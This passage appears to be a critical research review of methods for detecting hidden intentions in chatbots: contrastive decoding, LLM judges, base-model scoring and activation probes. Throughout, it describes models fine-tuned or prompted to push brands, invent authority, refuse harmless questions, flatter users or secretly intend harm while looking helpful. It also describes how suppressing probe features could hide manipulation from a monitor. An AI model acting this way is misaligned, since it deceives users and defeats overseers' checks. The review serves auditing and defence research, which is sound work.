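A continuation scores high if the normal model gives it a much higher probability than the suspect model does. Suppose a user asks for code that could use either of two machine learning toolkits, PyTorch or JAX. The normal model gives a PyTorch answer a probability of 0.6 and a JAX answer 0.1, while the suspect model gives them 0.001 and 0.9. The score is the natural log of the normal model's probability divided by the suspect model's, which is about 6.4 for PyTorch and −2.2 for JAX. The procedure therefore writes the PyTorch answer, which the suspect model is very unlikely to give.

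The continuations have to come from the normal model. Otherwise, gibberish with a probability of one in a million under the normal model and one in a billion under the suspect model would score 6.9, higher than both of them.

To test this method, the author first made a manipulative model. GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 requests for machine-learning code that didn't specify a toolkit, and answered each one in JAX and again in PyTorch. The author then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to make the JAX answers more likely and the PyTorch answers less likely. The trained model never used PyTorch on 50 new requests.

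The normal model was Mistral 7B. When contrastive decoding steered it away from the manipulative model's preferences, it produced PyTorch answers 2.85 times as often as it did alone. The two models split text into tokens differently, but this hardly matters because each scores the continuation as a whole.

The post is one author's proof of concept, with one pair of models and one planted omission. It doesn't give the rates behind the ratio, though Mistral can't have used PyTorch in more than about 35% of its answers to begin with, since 2.85 times that is 100%. It also doesn't compare the results with Qwen3-8B before the training, so some of the increase might be due to other differences between Mistral and Qwen. The planted omission was total, and a model that mentioned a competitor only slightly less often would presumably be harder to expose.

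The author also knew to count PyTorch answers. An investigator who didn't know this would have to spot the missing product among all the other differences between two models. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which studies preferences that developers plant through fine-tuning, sets a stricter standard in one of its tests, where an investigation succeeds only if it ends by naming the exact preference, such as one for Fanta.

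The author acknowledges that the method is slow, and that it can reveal what a model leaves out of its answer to a given question but can't find the questions on which the model is biased. It also requires the suspect model's probabilities. According to the post, OpenAI and Google supplied these for the most likely tokens and Anthropic did not. A company that was hiding something could withhold them. For everyday use, the author thinks it would probably work better to have a second model review every answer and comment on anything odd.

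The comparison also requires a normal model that doesn't share the omission, and it shows that the two models differ, but not why. Suppose a shopping assistant leaves out a child's car seat because the manufacturer has recalled it, and the normal model was trained before the recall. Contrastive decoding would then flag the dangerous seat as something the assistant was hiding.

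## Hidden intentions: language models as judges of chatbot answers

According to the contrastive-decoding post, a second model should simply review every answer in everyday use. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, January 2026, later revised) tested how well this works. The researchers gave language models chatbot answers, one at a time, and had them decide whether each contained a *hidden intention*, a covert pattern of behaviour that steers users towards some goal. The pattern can come from a quirk of training or from a developer who planted it, and the definition doesn't require that the model want anything.

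### The ten categories

The researchers drew their ten categories from social science research on how people influence one another. The last column lists the two topics on which they made chatbots show each behaviour.

| Category | What the answer does | What it gets from the user | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | Hedges to avoid taking a position | Reads certainty into it | AI; exercise |
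| Authority bias | Claims credentials, invents citations | Defers without scrutiny | Law; science |
| Safetyism | Refuses or dodges a harmless question | Comes to see the subject as off limits | Pizza; plants |
| Simulated consensus | Invents agreement among experts or peers | Goes along with the majority | Intermittent fasting; swimming |
| Unsafe coding | Supplies insecure code | Runs it | Python; Java |
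| Commercial manipulation | Promotes a brand covertly | Buys it | Cars; laptops |
| Political manipulation | Favours one ideology | Leans towards it | Immigration; equality |
| Selective personalisation | Mirrors and flatters the user's views | Keeps using the chatbot | Electric cars; remote work |
| Emotional manipulation | Uses guilt, fear, flattery or urgency | Accepts suggestions they would otherwise question | Worries about food; worries about work |
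| Disinformation and bias | States falsehoods confidently | Relies on them | China; Russia |

Most of these categories involve an intended reaction, such as deference or a purchase, but unsafe coding and disinformation mainly describe defects. The researchers write that models can spread false information "inadvertently", which is hard to reconcile with any kind of intention, and insecure code may simply be the best a weak model can write.

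### The testbed and its labels

To get answers with known labels, the researchers built chatbots from two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, and scripted them to misbehave on certain topics. One claims to be a senior lawyer and cites invented court cases whenever a user asks about the law, but answers other questions normally. Another changes the subject when a user mentions pizza. Each category has 200 prompts for its main setting and 200 for its alternate one, for a total of 4,000. ChatGPT wrote the prompts, about half of which trigger the planted behaviour.

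Three AI security researchers, two of them authors of the paper, checked 40 answers per category without seeing the labels. Their majority verdict matched the label 95% of the time on average. Agreement with the labels was lowest, at 87.5%, for safetyism and unsafe coding. On emotional manipulation, the three almost always agreed with one another, but their verdict contradicted four of the 40 labels, so the chatbot presumably hadn't always followed its script.

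The judges' results also suggest that some labels are wrong. Ten models checked 404 answers for authority bias, and six of them each made exactly 12 false alarms and missed exactly 7 cases. Different models are unlikely to reach identical totals through independent mistakes, so most of those 19 labels are probably errors. A labeling error rate of about 5% is respectable for a dataset like this, but it makes very low false-positive rates impossible to measure.

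### Classifiers that learned the topic

Before using judges, the researchers tried ordinary classifiers. They converted each prompt and answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text's content, and trained one classifier per category. These classifiers recognized the planted behaviour very reliably on the topic used in training.

On the alternate topic, the classifiers at first flagged many normal answers. When the researchers added normal answers on that topic to the training data, the classifiers' accuracy on the manipulated ones collapsed instead. A classifier that had learned to recognize dodged questions about pizza could not recognize dodged questions about plants. The classifiers did somewhat better on three categories, but the researchers attributed this to stock phrases in the answers. The ad detectors that relied on phrases such as "for those who" had much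 the same weakness.

### Judges with and without a named aim

A language-model judge needs no training examples, so one might expect it to cope better with new topics. The researchers varied how much the judge knew. It received a description of the one category to look for, or the definitions of all ten, or only a short list of general cues, such as vague phrasing, an unwarranted tone of authority and inappropriate emotional appeals. These are the averages over the ten categories for three OpenAI models:

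| Judge | Information in the prompt | Harmless answers flagged | Cases missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | One category | 10% | 12% | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | All ten categories | 29% | 9% | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | General cues | 19% | 20% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | One category | 11% | 18% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | All ten categories | 21% | 18% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | General cues | 10% | 27% | 0.75 |
| o3 | One category | 10% | 22% | 0.81 |
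| o3 | All ten categories | 13% | 33% | 0.71 |
| o3 | General cues | 3% | 52% | 0.57 |

F1 falls for all three models as the prompt gets less specific, and the researchers conclude that judges depend on prompts that specify what to look for. This is true on average, but the categories differ a lot.

Vague answers account for nearly half of GPT-4.1's misses with general cues. It missed 96% of them, and o3 missed all of them, even though vague or overly cautious phrasing was the first cue on the list. Excluding vague answers, GPT-4.1 missed 12% of cases with general cues and 10% with the category named. Naming the category mostly helped GPT-4.1 by lowering its false-positive rate from 21% to 11%.

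Vagueness may be so hard to catch because careful people hedge too. The researchers also looked for the ten behaviours in released models, and their example of vagueness is an answer from Qwen 4B that mentions studies on both sides of whether capital punishment deters crime. If the evidence is mixed, the answer is accurate and the user's uncertainty is warranted, but a judge would have to know the research to tell whether it is mixed.

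For commercial manipulation, naming the category made most judges worse. GPT-4.1's F1 was 0.84 with general cues and 0.75 with the category named, and GPT-5.4's fell from 0.81 to 0.59. The description in the prompt may be too narrow. It lists tactics such as recommending a single product, but one typical planted answer praises a Mercedes at length and also mentions Honda, Toyota, Audi and BMW. A judge using that list could reasonably classify the answer as balanced.

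Some of the prompts that are supposed to name the hidden intention don't name an aim. For safetyism, the judge only has to decide whether the answer addresses the question. For emotional manipulation, it decides whether the answer is "emotionally supportive", so it might fail a neutral answer. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on emotional manipulation with general cues (F1 of 0.89) than with this prompt (0.87). The experiment is therefore more a test of whether describing a symptom helps the judge than of whether knowing the intended reaction does.

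The definitions of all ten categories come closer to stating the intended reactions. For example, the one for authority bias mentions getting the user to defer without scrutiny. But GPT-4.1 flagged 88% of the harmless political answers when given these definitions, compared with 25% when given general cues. This may be because a balanced answer about a controversial policy looks a lot like strategic vagueness, which the definitions describe. GPT-5.4 flagged only 6% of the same answers, so the problem isn't inherent to the prompt. On code, GPT-5.4 flagged 87% of the supposedly safe programs. Many of those may be insecure by accident, since models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters wrote them. The three human annotators also agreed least on code.

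The researchers acknowledge that some false alarms arise because they gave each answer only one label, and a judge may have spotted a different, real problem. They rightly add that this can't explain the misses.

Perfect scores in this test can mislead as well. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and o3 all identified simulated consensus without error when the prompt named it. The planted answers use phrases such as "experts widely agree", and the normal ones apparently don't. One planted answer uses that phrase to claim that swimming is good for the heart, which experts do agree on, though the survey the answer cites looks invented. To test whether a judge can tell real agreement from invented agreement, the researchers would need honest answers that report a real consensus in the same words.

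### Cautious and trigger-happy judges

With general cues, o3 missed 52% of cases and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released at about the same time, missed only 2% but wrongly flagged 66%. The researchers take the contrast as evidence that even leading models can't be relied on as judges.

The two models may also differ mainly in their thresholds for answering yes. Because each judge answered only yes or no, the results can't separate poor recognition of manipulation from a badly placed threshold. With scores from 0 to 100, the researchers could have computed an AUROC, and an auditor could have chosen a threshold to suit the job.

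Models that reason at length before they answer did no better overall. The researchers could read the reasoning of one of them, Qwen QwQ-32B, and found that it often led the model to judge a manipulative answer benign. They also conclude that stronger models don't help, because GPT-5.4 has a lower F1 than GPT-4.1. The comparison with a named category is a little uncertain, since several of GPT-5.4's rates don't match a whole number of test answers, which suggests that its scores cover only part of the set. With general cues, GPT-5.4 missed more cases but made about half as many false alarms, so which model is better there depends on how common manipulation is.

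### What a flag is worth when manipulation is rare

In the testbed, half of the answers are manipulative. In ordinary use the share is presumably much smaller, and the share of flags that are right falls with it. This follows from Bayes' rule. If π is the prevalence, the share of all answers that are manipulative, then

precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π))

The numerator is the share of answers that the judge flags correctly, and the denominator is the share that it flags, correctly or not.

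Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers (1%) are manipulative. With general cues, GPT-4.1 flags 80% of them, or 80 answers, and misses the other 20. It also flags 19% of the 9,900 harmless answers, or 1,881. Only about 4% of its 1,961 flags are correct, so a human reviewer would have to read about 25 flagged answers to find one that is manipulative.

The same calculation for other judges with general cues gives:

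| Judge | Precision at 50% prevalence | At 10% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 32% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| o3 | 94% | 64% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |

F1 does not show which model's flags are most trustworthy when manipulation is rare, because that depends mostly on false alarms. o3 has by far the lowest F1 of the OpenAI models in the table, but its flags are the most trustworthy at every prevalence. It still misses too many cases to be useful to anyone who needs to catch most of them.

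Even when GPT-4.1 is told which category to look for, its precision at 1% prevalence is about 8%. If an auditor ran ten such judges on every answer, one per category, and each wrongly flagged 10% of harmless answers independently of the others, about 65% of harmless answers would get at least one flag. For half of the flags to be right at 1% prevalence, a judge that finds 80% of cases needs a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. Correcting label errors wouldn't raise precision enough either. When GPT-4.1 isn't told the category, its false-positive rate is 19%. If 5 of those 19 percentage points were correct flags on mislabelled answers, its precision would rise from 4% to between 5% and 6%.

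Nobody knows the true prevalence, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured something related. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. It found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, for instance because Claude confirmed a user's elaborate beliefs about being followed. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for some kind of *disempowerment*, which also includes handing over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. Neither figure measures an intention to manipulate, and many users had asked for the answers they got. If we use these figures as rough stand-ins for prevalence, GPT-4.1's precision would be 27% at a prevalence of 8% and 0.3% at 0.076%.

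The study by Sharma and colleagues also suggests that judges can have a low false-positive rate. It used Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, after a smaller model had screened out irrelevant conversations. This procedure rated only 0.076% of conversations as severe, so even if all those ratings were wrong, its false-positive rate was at most about 0.08%. That is some 250 times lower than GPT-4.1's 19%. A four-step scale with a demanding top level probably helped, as did the large share of conversations about software (about 40%). The harmless answers in the testbed may also be much easier to mistake for manipulation than a typical chat, because they came from weak models and sometimes dealt with delicate subjects.

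Even a very low false-positive rate can greatly inflate the count of a very rare event. If the judge wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the cases it rated severe would be false alarms. The researchers report that over 95% of the judge's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this measure is too coarse to rule out such an error rate.

### Why steering is hard to recognize, and what that means for a ban

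Srivastav and colleagues attribute the failures to the nature of steering. Hidden intentions are meant to change what users believe or do, and no fixed pattern of language goes with that. A remark such as "That's a great perspective" can build rapport or keep someone comfortable in their existing views, depending on who reads it and what they asked. Harmless behaviour is equally hard to define. In the testbed, a normal answer is whatever the chatbot produces when its script isn't triggered, but a released model has no such reference version.

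They argue from this that enforcing the EU AI Act's ban on some manipulative AI systems depends on a kind of detection that current methods can't deliver. They describe their testbed as a best case because the planted behaviour is overt, and they expect real audits to go worse.

The argument is convincing for a regulator who wants to scan millions of answers for any kind of manipulation. But Article 5 also requires actual or likely significant harm, so most of the planted behaviour would fall outside the ban. And an investigation usually starts with a complaint about a particular product, which considerably raises the prior probability of manipulation. Investigators may also be able to obtain the operator's instructions, which are far better evidence than the wording of an answer.

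Auditors can also judge a system by many answers at once. Suppose GPT-4.1 reviews 200 answers from a shopping assistant. If the assistant does not manipulate, GPT-4.1 should flag about 38 of them, give or take 6. If it manipulates in a fifth of its answers, the expected number of flags is about 62, which an assistant that does not manipulate would be very unlikely to reach by chance. A judge that is nearly useless on single answers could therefore expose a system that manipulates often, but not one that manipulates in 1% of its answers, where the expected number is 39. The method also requires knowing how often the judge flags an assistant of the same type that does not manipulate, so the missing reference version is a problem here too. The researchers leave audits across many interactions to future work.

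Their evidence from released models is weaker than their summary suggests. They report finding all ten behaviours in "deployed, state-of-the-art LLMs", but most of the models are small open ones, several from 2023 or 2024. Some of the prompts practically request the failure. One begins by telling the model it is a licensed pharmacist, and they count the model's agreement as authority bias. The clearest case of manipulation comes from a larger model, xAI's Grok 3, which described a user who felt fat and had ordered a family-size pizza as "drowning in grease and self-indulgence". These examples show that such answers occur, but not how often.

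### Judges on longer conversations

Manipulation in real chats often builds up over many turns, but the testbed contains only single answers. Judges have had similar difficulties with longer conversations. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 models as judges of chats with AI companions, and many had low precision on manipulation. Mistral Medium 3 wrongly flagged 90% of harmless conversations, some of which were role-play. In *Unknown Unknowns*, the same model with general cues wrongly flagged only 4% of harmless answers, so a false-positive rate measured on one kind of text may not hold for another.

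*CogManip* (2026) tests 13 models for manipulative behaviour over several turns. GPT-4o plays the human user and is also the only judge. If GPT-4o overlooks a tactic, such as vagueness, a model that exploits it would still be recorded as well behaved.

Google DeepMind checked its judge more carefully. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had a judge look for eight cues in conversations about public policy. Several of the cues are named after the reaction they aim to produce, such as appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. The researchers compared the judge's decisions with 5,401 annotations from crowd workers and with others from experts and their own team. Because they had checked it only on answers about public policy, they didn't use it in their experiments on finance and health.

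The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the researchers had told Gemini 3 Pro to use such cues in pursuit of a covert goal, and in 8.8% when they gave the model only the goal and told it not to deceive. The gap is large enough to show that the judge detects a real difference between the two sets of responses. But because the judge checks each response for eight cues, a fair part of the 8.8% could be false alarms.

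"False urgency" is a more useful category than "urgency" because it takes into account whether the urgency is warranted, but a judge would often need facts from outside the conversation to apply it.

### Scoring the aims instead of asking for them

One can try to estimate the likelihood term in Bayes' rule directly instead of asking a judge for a yes or a no. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, does this with a *base model*, which has been trained to continue text but not yet trained further to be an assistant.

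Amram first used a prompt to give Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a small open assistant, a secret desire to harm the user. The prompt also instructed it to act helpful, harmless and honest because it had no opportunity to do harm. The assistant then gave advice on 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands back too much change. Amram removed every answer with a visible trace of ill will, leaving only answers that looked like ordinary, decent advice.

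Next, the base version of Olmo processed each answer twice, as part of a transcript. One transcript opened with a description of an assistant that "secretly wants to inflict harm upon the user", and the other with a neutral description. The score is the difference in log-probability:

score = log P(answer | harmful assistant) − log P(answer | neutral assistant)

A score of 0.7 means the answer is about twice as probable under the harmful description. Single answers give weak evidence, so Amram added up the scores of 30 answers. The total distinguished the secretly harmful assistant from an ordinary one with an AUROC of 0.94. When judging the same answers, GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.48, and the assistant that wrote them had 0.36, which is worse than guessing. A base model from a different family, Qwen, still reached 0.82.

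These numbers are striking, but the method detects traces of an instruction, not manipulation. The answers steered nobody towards anything harmful, and innocent instructions leave traces too. When Amram replaced the description of a harmful assistant with one that mentioned only "a hidden intention", the score still identified the harmful assistant, with an AUROC of 0.95. But it identified an assistant that had been told to love owls even more reliably, with an AUROC of 1.00. A chatbot might therefore fail such a test because a company had asked it to be cheerful.

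The auditor therefore needs a list of specific suspicions. Given six candidate instructions and 30 answers, the base model chose the right instruction 56% of the time. The judges did no better than guessing, which would be right 17% of the time. Amram also found that the scores overstate the evidence, so an auditor can't simply multiply them by a prior to apply Bayes' rule. Correcting the scores requires running the suspect model under each candidate instruction, which an outsider often can't do.

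All the hidden aims in these tests came from a prompt. An aim that arises in training, as the booking assistant's did, may leave less evidence, and nobody would have written a description of it for the auditor to test.

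## Linear probes for persuasion in conversations

Language-model judges and Amram's base model both use the text of an answer, while a probe uses a model's activations, which might contain information that a judge's verdict doesn't reflect. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) describe the probes in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* as the first for persuasion. They built them to follow a conversation turn by turn and find the point at which someone is persuaded.

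### Seven small classifiers

The researchers ran each conversation through Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. At its 26th layer, the model computes a list of 3,072 numbers for every token. The probe takes the list h for one token, such as the last one in a turn, and computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W is a table of learned weights with one row per class, and b adds a constant to each class's score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the scores for logical, emotional and credibility appeals were 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, their probabilities would be 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Training changes only W and b, not the language model.

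One probe estimates whether the persuasion succeeded. Five others each estimate whether the listener is high or low in one of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The last estimates whether the persuader is appealing to logic, emotion or credibility.

GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, about 100 per class. A linear probe with 3,072 inputs can fit almost any labelling of 200 examples, even a random one, so only its performance on new conversations means much. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a study of probes for concepts such as ambition, randomized the labels as a check, and accuracy fell to about 50%.

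Jaipersaud and colleagues used two test sets. In PersuasionForGood, one online worker tries to persuade another to donate some of their pay to Save the Children. These conversations average 20 turns and include small talk and goodbyes, and a conversation counts as a success if the listener decided to donate. In DailyPersuasion, GPT-powered agents play both sides for about 10 turns and get straight to the point. GPT-4 labeled which of these conversations succeeded, and its labels agreed well with a manual check of 50 conversations (kappa 0.80).

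Most of the original conversations ended in success, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write extra failures. The charity test then had 232 successes and 169 failures, and the other test had 93 of each. This weakens the charity test somewhat, because people wrote the successes while GPT-4.1 wrote some of the failures. The probe was not trained to distinguish human from machine writing, but its scores could still differ between the two.

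### Accuracy by turn

The researchers calculated an AUROC after each turn, using only the conversation up to that point. On DailyPersuasion, it stayed low for most of the conversation, then rose sharply to 1.0 at the second-to-last turn. Listeners in these dialogues typically object until the last turn or two and then agree. The researchers chose the 26th layer partly for its results on this test set, so the score is slightly inflated.

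On the charity conversations, the AUROC was low over the first seven turns, peaked at turns 8, 10 and 12, and was low again from turn 16. The peak comes when listeners usually say whether they will give. In one example, the listener shows willingness at turn 10, and the two people spend the remaining turns discussing how to pay and saying goodbye. Such turns after the listener's answer made the predictions worse.

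These curves suggest that the probe detects a decision after the listener has stated it. The personality probes seemed to give an earlier signal. Flagging listeners with very low agreeableness or very high neuroticism caught a large share of the failures by turns 3 to 5, with few false alarms. But in the paper's example of a failed conversation, the listener had already declined at turn 4, so this earlier signal may not be a prediction either.

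Prompting Llama without a probe produced nearly the same peaks at about the same turns. Neither method was consistently better at estimating personality. For instance, the probe was best on extraversion, and the prompted model was best on conscientiousness.

The probe's clearest advantage was in identifying the type of appeal, but that comparison is weak. GPT-4 and a human annotator had agreed poorly on these labels (kappa of 0.33), so the researchers had no reliable answers to score against. They used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, as the reference and measured how far each method's average probabilities were from GPT-4.1 Nano's at each turn. The probe was closer on most turns. However, two methods can match on average while disagreeing about every conversation, and GPT-4.1 Nano apparently labelled greetings as emotional appeals.

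The probes were also much faster than prompting, but the timing leaves out the work of computing the activations. Those activations already exist if the probe is attached to the chatbot doing the persuading. An auditor with a finished transcript would first have to run Llama on it, although one run provides the activations for every turn, whereas prompting needs a new question each time.

### A friendly goodbye and a clarifying question

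The probes' mistakes suggest what the probes respond to. In one conversation where persuasion failed, the success probability drops when the listener writes "I just can't see doing that", then climbs again at the end, when the two wish each other a good day. In another, the agreeableness score falls sharply when the listener asks for more information about the charity, though that listener later gave 50 cents.

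Jaipersaud and colleagues also found that deleting "No" or "Not" from a refusal raised the probe's success probability considerably, while deleting "Ok" from an acceptance had a weaker effect. The probe seems to detect assent in the listener's wording. They compared the probes with prompted models but not with simple word counts, so it's unclear how much the activations contribute. *What are They Thinking?* could detect its concepts from an average of the words' initial embeddings, before the model had processed any context.

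The success probe's label records whether the persuader got a donation, not which reaction the persuader intended. Every persuader in the charity conversations wanted a donation, so a perfect probe for the intended reaction would give the same answer for all of them. Whether they got one depends in large part on the listener's budget, and a manipulative appeal that failed would get a low score from the success probe.

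The label for the type of appeal leaves out the aim, as propaganda labels do. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) found that chatbots use persuasive techniques pervasively and unprompted, which makes this omission a bigger problem in chatbot conversations.

Neither label shows whether a persuader's claim is warranted. One persuader tells a listener that 86% of donations go directly to the programmes, and gets a donation. Another, asked how much actually helps the children, answers "one hundred percent" and gets nothing. At most one of these figures can be right, but both persuaders are trying to make the charity look trustworthy. A perfect probe for persuasion success would rank the first persuader above the second. This ranking favours the more plausible claim, but only because the second listener refused to donate.

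### Reading models and writing models

Llama processed these conversations but wrote none of them. This makes it a *reading model*, as opposed to a *writing model*, which produces the text. Jaipersaud and colleagues call Llama a proxy and expect their method to be most useful on a model that is itself persuading someone. Such a model's activations might also reflect a hidden instruction or a goal from training.

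Probes don't necessarily transfer between text a model reads and text it writes. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), a probe caught none of one model's self-generated rationalizations but all of the externally written ones with the same meaning. According to Papernotes' *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, a summary of a 2026 conference paper, probes are robust for behaviours that are evident in the text, but those for behaviours that depend on intent, such as sycophancy, are fragile when the subject matter changes. More encouragingly, deception probes in *Rift* (2026) transferred between model families with a mean AUROC of 0.93, though transfer between models isn't the same as transfer from reading to writing.

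In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) studied the model that writes the text. They used a label closer to the intended reaction, which records whether the model attempts to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. From 36 pairs of answers with and without an attempt, they computed a direction in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. *Steering* the model, which means adding this direction to its activations as it writes, did not reliably make it attempt persuasion more often.

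After the researchers trained the model on honest arguments about harmless topics, the rate at which it tried to argue for conspiracy theories rose from 23% to 59%, though nobody had told it to persuade. Training can therefore also give a model an aim that nobody chose.

Even a perfect detector of persuasion attempts would not separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion. The simulated users in this study doubted whatever claim was under discussion, and before any extra training, the model tried to change their minds in 91% of conversations about harmless facts. A detector would therefore have flagged the model most often when it was trying to convince users of something true.

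### Probes that learn the dataset

A new label won't help if the probe can predict it from unrelated features of the data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured this problem for probes that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to get around a chatbot's safety training. The data came from 18 sources, six of them entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. A probe could therefore do well by recognizing, for example, that a text looked like the office emails in one of the harmless sources.

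A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test data both included examples from every source. The AUROC was 0.912 when Fomin held out each source in turn and tested on it. Across four models, the gap between the two setups was 8 to 16.5 points, and several standard remedies failed to close it. A separate classifier identified the source of a text with 96.6% accuracy.

Fomin also looked for the shortcuts themselves with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at once, and each feature ideally corresponds to one concept. For each feature j, Fomin computed how much of its weight in the classifier survives the loss of a dataset:

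retention of j = the lowest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.1, so the feature is useful mainly because of that dataset. Depending on the model, 28% to 44% of the top features were shortcuts of this kind.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report an even more extreme case in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. Their probes distinguished three types of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance once the researchers removed information about the source, the number of answer options and the length. Each type came from a single dataset, so the probes could have reached 100% by identifying the dataset, and removing whatever identifies the dataset also removes the label. Neither result therefore shows whether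 the model represents types of reasoning.

A collection of charity appeals from one website and scams from another would have this flaw, and so would a test that compares a chatbot's sales messages with encyclopedia articles.

### How to train a probe for the intended reaction

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot's answer about smoke alarms is meant to inform the reader, frighten them or sell them an alarm. They could proceed like this:

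1. **Assign the aims.** A hidden instruction gives the writing model one aim at a time. Some of the informative answers should also come with a hidden but harmless instruction, such as to be cheerful, because Amram's scores picked up a love of owls as readily as a wish to do harm.
2. **Match the topics.** The model answers every question under every aim, with the same facts available and at about the same length.
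3. **Check that the aim made a difference.** *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), which trains probes to detect reliance on a hint, labels its examples by comparing the probability of the hinted answer with and without the hint. The same comparison would show which answers the hidden aim had hardly affected.
4. **Leave out the instruction's own activations.** The instruction states the label, so the probe should use only the tokens of the answer.
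5. **Paraphrase.** The instructions in the test should have different wording from those in training. For a probe on a reading model, another program can reword the finished answers as well.
6. **Hold out whole topics and whole aims.** *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), which probes models that are themselves the target of persuasion, keeps all the appeals about one question in the same part of the data. A probe for aims needs at least that much separation.

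The hardest part is handling aims held out of training. Softmax probabilities add up to 1 over the classes used in training, so a probe trained on selling, frightening and informing must classify an attempt to prolong the conversation as one of those three. One could instead train a probe with two classes, one for informing and one for seeking some further reaction, and test it on an aim left out of training. That probe would be more useful for flagging texts, but it would no longer identify which reaction a text seeks.

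The researchers could then run the finished answers through the same model without the hidden instructions. If a probe does equally well on these activations, the activations from when the model wrote the answers contained no useful information beyond the text. If it does worse, the first probe may have detected only the instruction, since attention carries information from the prompt into the activations for the answer's tokens. That would be of limited use, because an auditor with access to the activations can usually read the prompt too.

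The more valuable test would therefore use an aim that the model picked up in training and that appears in no prompt, as with the booking assistant that learned to lie to users. It is unclear whether a probe trained on instructed aims would detect such an aim.

The same design could test for warrant. Of the prompts that ask for a midnight deadline, half could include the fact that the sale ends then, and half the fact that it restarts in the morning. If the two resulting messages are identical, a reading model without the prompts could not distinguish them, but a probe on the writing model might, because that model had the fact in its prompt when it wrote the message.

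### Does the model use what the probe detects?

An accurate probe may rely on features that accompany an aim but don't cause the behaviour. Such features may disappear in a different setting, and changing them wouldn't change the behaviour.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They instructed the model to answer deceptively when judging whether statements were true. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into features, and ranked the features in two ways: by how strongly the probe weighted them, and by how much they affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

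They then removed features and counted how many of the model's answers changed. Removing 16 features from the top of both rankings changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The difference between the shared and probe-only features was smaller when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. In that test, removing the shared features changed 12% of the answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%.

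Removing the probe's own features shifted its score by 24% in relative terms, compared with 5% for the shared features. So a company that suppressed the features its manipulation probe weighted most heavily might lower the probe's score a good deal but leave most of the manipulation in place.

The best direction for detecting a property may also differ from the best one for steering it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared several ways to compute directions in Llama-3.1-8B for properties including whether a conversation is "high-stakes", with serious real-world consequences. Logistic regression, the usual method for probes, was best at detecting this property in new conversations, with an AUROC of 0.77. A simpler direction, the difference between the average activations of the two classes, scored 0.74 but was far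 better for steering.

The researchers steered the model's activations on a low-stakes transcript and asked it whether the transcript was high-stakes. On a scale where 1 is the normal gap between the two kinds of transcript, the simpler direction moved its answer by 1.34 and the logistic regression direction by 0.32. The researchers also steered the model while it wrote its own replies. On new conversations, even the better direction raised a judge's rating of those replies only from 1.7 to 2.4 out of 10. Steering therefore had a large effect on how the model assessed a text but little effect on what it wrote, which is another reason not to assume that a result from a reading model applies to a writing model.

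### Features for fear and approval

There is little research on features for specific reactions. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) found sparse-autoencoder features that a model uses to infer emotions from text, including fear. Removing some of them weakened the model's "fear" answer, and restoring related features in later layers recovered 73% to 105% of the loss. However, the task was to recognize the emotion in a text, which can differ from the reaction the writer wants. For example, a fake bank employee can write calmly while trying to make a customer panic.

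*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) steers several traits at once to make a model produce harmful conversations. Such a model could supply examples for training a detector, although the steering would leave traces in the activations.

The most developed work concerns sycophancy, where the intended reaction is presumably approval. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) separates three behaviours: sycophantic agreement, such as agreeing with a user who claims that 18 − 12 = 5; genuine agreement, such as agreeing with a user who says 6; and praise, such as telling the user that they are brilliant. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer.

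For each behaviour, they computed a direction w from the activations h:

w = average h with the behaviour − average h without it

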